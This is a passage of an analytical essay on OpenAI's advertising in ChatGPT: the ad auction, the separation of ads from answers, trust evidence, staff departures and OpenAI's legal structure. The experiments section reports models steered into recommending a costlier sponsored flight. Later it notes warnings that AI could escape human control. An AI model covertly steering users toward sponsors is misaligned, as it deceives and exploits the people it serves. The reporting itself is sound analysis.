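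OpenAI strengthened one commitment to users by including a free option in its promise that they will always have a way to avoid ads. That option is more limited than the launch post suggested, since people who choose it may lose image generation and the research tool as well as some of their messages. The help page also confirms that Go subscribers can't use it.

### How OpenAI selects an ad

OpenAI described its system for selecting ads in October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) sets out the steps. For example, someone planning a walking holiday might mention, three messages in, that their boots leak.

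1. The ads system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that put texts with similar meanings close together. It uses them to search for ads that might fit.
2. A language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. It considers several messages together, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, so it can connect the boots with the holiday.
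3. Filters remove duplicates and ads that break OpenAI's policies, miss the advertiser's chosen audience or exceed its budget. Other checks cover relevance and engagement, which here probably means how likely the person is to respond to the ad.
4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check drops any ad that is unsuitable or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

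OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price." In a standard auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, so a shop that bids $3 a click with a score of 0.8 beats one that bids $5 with a score of 0.4.

A: 5 × 0.4 = 2.0  B: 3 × 0.8 = 2.4

Shop B wins because its ad is the better match, even though shop A bid more. Shop B pays just enough to stay ahead, 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50. Shop A could have won by bidding more than $6.

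OpenAI has also changed what it sells in these auctions. At launch advertisers paid for views. In May OpenAI let them pay for clicks, and by the end of August most campaigns either paid for clicks or aimed at outcomes such as purchases. OpenAI's stated basis for choosing ads also shifted toward outcomes. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes OpenAI's documentation in May as basing selection "primarily on relevance," whereas the October guide bases it on "expected relevance and outcomes."

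To target purchases, the system has to predict who will buy, which it learns from conversion tracking data. Hitzig's worry about manipulation seems strongest to me here. A system trained to produce sales could learn that people buy more readily when they are lonely or discouraged, without anyone at OpenAI intending it. OpenAI says its safeguards help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts. That is the right protection, but the company has not shown how often it works.

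### What the separation protects

OpenAI runs its ads on separate services, models and code from those that write ChatGPT's answers. An advertiser therefore can't pay for a mention in an answer, and a fault in the ads system doesn't delay the reply. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ad. AI Beat (2026), summarizing an outside analysis, reported that ads reach the browser in the same stream of data as the answer, which is compatible with OpenAI's account that it produces the two separately.

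The separation doesn't stop OpenAI from changing ChatGPT to benefit its advertising business. For example, OpenAI could test two versions of ChatGPT and release the one whose users click on more ads. Advertising would then influence every answer the new version gives, even if the two systems remain separate and no advertiser alters an answer. Users couldn't detect this because, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights pointed out, they can't examine how OpenAI trains its models.

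The promise not to optimize for time spent has the same problem, since checking it would require OpenAI's internal records of which measurements decided the release of each model. Charging advertisers for clicks instead of views weakens one incentive, because OpenAI no longer earns money from every ad a person sees. It also brings ChatGPT closer to Google's search ads, as Simo had predicted. But longer conversations still create more chances for a click, and OpenAI now has more reason to want conversations about shopping.

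### Evidence on trust

OpenAI has published two statements about how users reacted to the ads. On 26 March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low ad dismissal rates. On 31 August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong." OpenAI gave no figures in either statement, and it didn't explain how it measures trust or say whether it compared people who saw ads with people who didn't. A low dismissal rate could mean that people like the ads or that they ignore them. Both statements predate the visual format and the test of sponsored agents.

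Even good figures on user trust would not measure whether the ads deserve that trust, which mattered to Hitzig. People who don't notice that an ad reached them at a weak moment have no reason to trust ChatGPT less. Trust scores also don't show how OpenAI would protect users from manipulation and exploitation, which Senator Edward Markey had asked the company in a January letter published by his office.

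In August, outside researchers Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published an audit of ChatGPT's ads using 91 accounts, each simulating a different kind of user. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, accounts simulating lower-income users were more likely to see ads, and most of the ads were for consumer goods. Either advertisers' choices or OpenAI's selection system could produce that pattern.

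*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026), a study for the search-marketing company SE Ranking, tested 50,006 shopping-related prompts in the US. About a quarter produced an ad, and one in seven ads was on the wrong topic. The system often misjudged even what people wanted to buy, which makes precise emotional targeting seem less likely for now.

### Experiments on ads in chatbots

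Some of the most worrying experiments concern a kind of advertising that OpenAI says it does not run. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers adapted an open-source model to include personalized ads in its answers. According to a summary in *LLMAdBench* (2026), the 179 participants often failed to recognize the ads and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed advertising. This shows why it matters that ads don't influence answers, but it is little evidence of how people respond to ads in a labeled box below the answer.

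Models can also be easy to steer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gently instructed 23 models to favor a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most recommended it. The new study found that a short request for a table stopped the sponsored recommendations in twelve models, but a user would have to suspect the problem before thinking to try it.

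Research on ads kept separate from the answer has mostly examined whether people will tolerate them. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that free users preferred a service with ads, while paying subscribers preferred to keep paying. Another study used a mock ChatGPT page to test whether more intrusive ad formats changed how people used the service. Participants searched for discount clothes while imagining that ChatGPT carried ads, a task very different from the private conversations that concerned Hitzig.

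The better evidence that labeled ads change what people buy comes from the advertising business. OpenAI reported in October that a measurement company had found a statistically significant increase in purchases for Dose, a wellness brand, and that 67 percent of the additional purchases came from new customers. OpenAI chose which results to publicize, so they probably overstate the typical effect. OpenAI was also exploring experiments that compare sales across regions, which could measure how many purchases the ads cause but not how many buyers were glad they bought.

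## The dispute over what OpenAI's mission requires

OpenAI defends its advertising as a way to carry out its mission, which is to ensure that AGI, roughly AI that can think as well as people do, benefits all of humanity. It stresses the word "all", arguing that ads fund access for people who would otherwise get a worse ChatGPT or none. Critics appeal to the same mission but question whether people benefit from a chatbot whose owner earns money by influencing what they buy.

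### Access and impartiality

Five days after OpenAI announced the plan, Sarah Friar told a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the mission was AGI for humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). In April, Altman added a political argument in *Our principles* (2026). He wrote that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold that power in a decentralized way, so OpenAI wants to give capable AI to as many people as possible.

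The access argument is a good one for having ads at all, though ChatGPT had a free version for three years without them. Ads bring in money for higher limits and better models, and cover some of the losses that investors would otherwise have to cover. The argument is much weaker for personalization. OpenAI started running ads without personalization in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so free access there evidently didn't depend on mining people's past chats. To defend personalization on grounds of access, OpenAI would need to show how much extra money it brings in and how much of that goes to the Free tier, and it has published neither figure.

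The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights worried that advertising revenue would affect how OpenAI trains its models, which users can't examine. The center also doubted that advertisers would settle for a labeled box, and noted that Simo had already suggested letting people ask an ad questions. The later test of sponsored agents partly confirmed this. The center wanted regulators to require independent audits and separate teams for optimizing ads and aligning models.

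Raffaele Ciriello, who teaches information systems at the University of Sydney, described a problem that ads could cause even if ChatGPT's answers are impartial. In the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026), he imagined someone asking how to wind down after a stressful day and seeing an ad for alcohol delivery. The question isn't obviously about health, so the ad could comply with all of OpenAI's principles unless the company turned away alcohol advertisers. Ciriello proposed a public alternative to commercial chatbots, like Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model without ads. A public model would also support access to AI, but only if it were good enough for people to choose it over ChatGPT.

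Another objection predates the ads. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, warned in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) against treating useful AI tools as the main way to fulfil the mission. Under that interpretation, nothing would distinguish OpenAI from an ordinary AI company. The argument that ads serve the mission by funding free access has the same weakness, because it would justify almost any source of income if some of the money helped to pay for free users.

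Hitzig conceded more to OpenAI than these critics did. At the end of her essay, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that she most feared two outcomes, a technology that manipulates the people who use it for free and one that benefits only those who can afford it. She thought OpenAI could avoid both. She therefore saw access as part of the mission, but did not think it excused the way OpenAI paid for it. GMX's *Anthropic AI researcher quits to write poetry* reports that she told the BBC's Newsnight it was dangerous to build a business that profits from people's new relationships with chatbots "before we understand them," and called for regulation.

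Altman's April principles offer some support for Hitzig's position. He wrote that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI alone and that democratic processes should play a part. Hitzig's proposed board would have applied that idea to advertising, where OpenAI still makes the decisions itself. Altman also promised to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax constraints "with more evidence." Less than four months later, OpenAI began accepting some health and finance advertisers without having published any figures to support its claims about user trust.

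### OpenAI's response to Hitzig

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Hitzig's argument directly. It did not immediately respond when CNN asked for comment the week she resigned. After the Newsnight interview, a spokesperson said that OpenAI's "pursuit of advertising is always in support of" its mission and of making AI more accessible. This repeats the January mission principle almost word for word, except that the spokesperson referred to AI, rather than AGI, benefiting humanity.

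The statement addresses whether ads can support access, but Hitzig had already accepted that they could. She asked what would stop OpenAI from breaking its rules once it depended on the income. Simo came closer to answering this when she discussed Google and Facebook, but that interview took place before the essay appeared. Roon did argue with the essay, but he was an employee posting his own views.

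OpenAI's general answer is that its principles will last. Its launch post ended with a list of what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. The Canadian policy clinic CIPPIC objected that the company wrote its principles in the present tense and never committed to keeping them. The list makes that objection too harsh, but neither it nor the rest of the post includes OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent, the one most relevant to Hitzig's worry about engagement.

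### The exchange with Anthropic

Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials showed chatbots slipping sales pitches into personal advice. They never named OpenAI, but it was clearly the target. Tangermann reported in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman called the commercials "dishonest" and accused Anthropic of "doublespeak." He had a point, because answer independence rules out what the commercials depicted. Anthropic could reply that in its slogan it claimed only that ads were coming to AI, which was true.

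Altman also wrote that Anthropic sold an expensive product to "rich people," whereas OpenAI was committed to free access because "access creates agency." He added that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the US used Claude, according to AIChief. If so, OpenAI was reaching far more people, but ChatGPT had won those free users before it carried any ads, so the comparison is weak evidence that it needed ads. Claude also had a free version, so "rich people" was an exaggeration.

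Anthropic backed up the commercials with a published commitment to keep Claude free of ads. *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, doubted that this would age well and guessed that Anthropic would eventually put ads in some other product. Like OpenAI's principles, the commitment is a company's statement about its own future conduct. But it is easier to check, because anyone using Claude would notice an ad, while no user can tell whether OpenAI has started optimizing for time spent.

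### Departures in the same week

The press treated Hitzig's resignation as one of several warnings from inside the industry. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* mentioned it next to a post by Hieu Pham, another OpenAI employee, who wrote that he finally felt the "existential threat" from AI, a threat Hitzig's essay does not mention.

On the day the essay appeared, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had recently broken up the seven-person team and moved its members to other jobs. OpenAI had formed the team in September 2024 to explain its mission to employees and the public. According to Data Phoenix, the team was also supposed to ensure that the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission. According to Particle's summary, *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*, OpenAI called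 the change routine and said the members would do similar work elsewhere. Achiam, who had led the team, would study how AI might change the world.

Nothing suggests that the mission alignment team supervised advertising, and Hitzig didn't mention the team. But she gave a broader reason for leaving than the ads alone, writing that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer." The end of the team is consistent with that complaint, but it could also have been part of an ordinary reorganization.

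Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation on 9 February, the day Hitzig left. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reproduced his post, which linked to a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, including AI and bioweapons. He wrote that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, but did not describe the pressure or name a decision he opposed. He planned to study poetry. CNN grouped his letter and Hitzig's essay in one "wave" of alarmed departures, although Hitzig, unlike Sharma, had objected to a particular policy and proposed alternatives.

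CNN also mentioned Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive whom OpenAI had fired after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a colleague, and denied that the firing was connected to the issues she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false." Her objection to a commercial product resembles Hitzig's, but she and OpenAI dispute why she left.

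### Earlier and later departures

Tom Cunningham, an economist and one of Hitzig's co-authors on the study of how people use ChatGPT, left OpenAI in the year before her resignation. Tangermann wrote that he did so "after reportedly voicing concerns" that AI would be bad for the economy, without stating that he left because of them.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, said in March 2026 that she had left over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons acting without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got." Like Hitzig, she mainly criticized how OpenAI made a decision, and she spoke warmly of Altman. But OpenAI's reply to her was more specific, with a spokesperson saying the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous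 weapons.

Chloé Bakalar left in late July, less than a year after joining. *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes her as OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and notes that Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, another senior safety figure, had also left that year. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up* (2026) connects her exit with mounting safety concerns. But according to *OpenAI ohne seine Ethikerin* (Januschewsky, 2026), her exit was first reported with no announcement, reason or successor. It's therefore a mistake to count her as a protester. Her work covered the ethics of model development, how people interact with AI, and machine consciousness. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI said that no single person or team was responsible for ethics because several research teams shared the work. It had said much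 the same about the mission alignment team.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October. He said he left because the company's culture was "broken," according to the news site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

### How Hitzig's complaint differs from one about catastrophe

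In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Coxon said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 percent. People who left OpenAI earlier had given similar warnings. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, called the race to AGI a risky gamble.

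Coxon's fear would come true only if a model became extremely capable and escaped human control, or helped someone do enormous damage. Hitzig's could come true even if ChatGPT behaved just as OpenAI intended and the ads system picked the ad most likely to lead to a sale, because a lonely user could still end up worse off.

The two objections also differ in their evidence and remedies. Hitzig could cite Facebook's conduct, and outsiders can count ads and test the targeting, while Coxon was mostly predicting what future systems will do. OpenAI could meet much of Hitzig's objection by giving up personalized ads, which would not make its models less powerful. Coxon, by contrast, left a company that had promised to run no ads in its chatbot.

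The complaints overlap. PBS described Anthropic and OpenAI as locked in competition while both prepared to sell shares to the public, and that kind of commercial pressure could weaken rules about dangerous models as well as rules about ads. Someone who accepts Hitzig's account of incentives has some reason to worry about safety promises too. But nothing in her essay suggests that she shares Coxon's view of how likely catastrophe is.

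### Freedom to criticize OpenAI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, pointed out that Hitzig could speak freely because OpenAI had changed its exit terms. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it was removing some of the harsher language.

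A month after Vox's report, a group of current and former employees accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the agreements might explain this. By 2026 Hitzig could attack the company's strategy in a national newspaper, but she presumably still had to protect confidential information, and her essay reads as if she did. When she wrote that OpenAI was already optimizing for daily users, she cited published reports, even though she had worked there for two years. Former employees can give their opinions under the new terms, but the public doesn't get to see the internal evidence behind them.

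### What OpenAI's legal structure requires

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It appoints the Group's directors, can replace them at any time, and held 26 percent of the shares when the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

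The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object if certain conditions were met. The most important condition concerns safety and security. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the Group's board to "consider only the Mission" on those issues, and not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware News (2025) listed the same condition and a requirement that the Group use the principles in OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of how it would pursue the mission. One of those principles is that benefits should be broadly distributed, which OpenAI could cite in favor of ads.

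On matters other than safety and security, the directors must consider the mission but can balance it against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain answered the question of whether profit ranks below the mission with "Yes for safety and security decisions; otherwise no." It regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, and the rule does not seem to explicitly cover advertising either.

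Suppose OpenAI found that ads based on past chats earned 20 percent more than ads based on the current conversation, but reached more people when they were distressed. The board could weigh the extra income against the harm if it treated the choice as a business decision, but it would have to ignore the income if it treated the choice as a safety issue. The memorandum counts all decisions of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee as safety and security issues, so the committee might be able to bring the question under the stricter rule by taking it up. But the committee's main job is to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can halt a release. A new version of ChatGPT that made people more dependent on it would fit that job better than a change in how OpenAI ranks ads.

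The Foundation could also replace directors who it thought were betraying the mission through advertising, and the attorneys general can step in if it neglects its duties. There are two practical obstacles. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the Group's board, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been disciplining themselves. Shareholders can also remove the Group's directors by a two-thirds vote. Microsoft held about 27 percent and employees and other investors 47 percent, so together they had

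27 + 47 = 74 percent

That was enough for the other shareholders to remove a director who opposed profitable ads, even if the Foundation voted against the removal. But they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The Foundation, which is responsible for guarding the mission, has a financial reason to approve of more ads. Its 26 percent stake gains $2.6 billion for every $10 billion that advertising adds to the company's value. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair presents this as a strength, arguing that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit will have for philanthropy, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks (Taylor, 2025).

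OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it changes the Group's mission, and its senior executives must be available to meet with their offices at least quarterly. Officials could use those meetings to ask about advertising. The ads principles came out eleven weeks after the restructuring and are not among its conditions, so OpenAI could rewrite them without changing the mission or triggering that notice.
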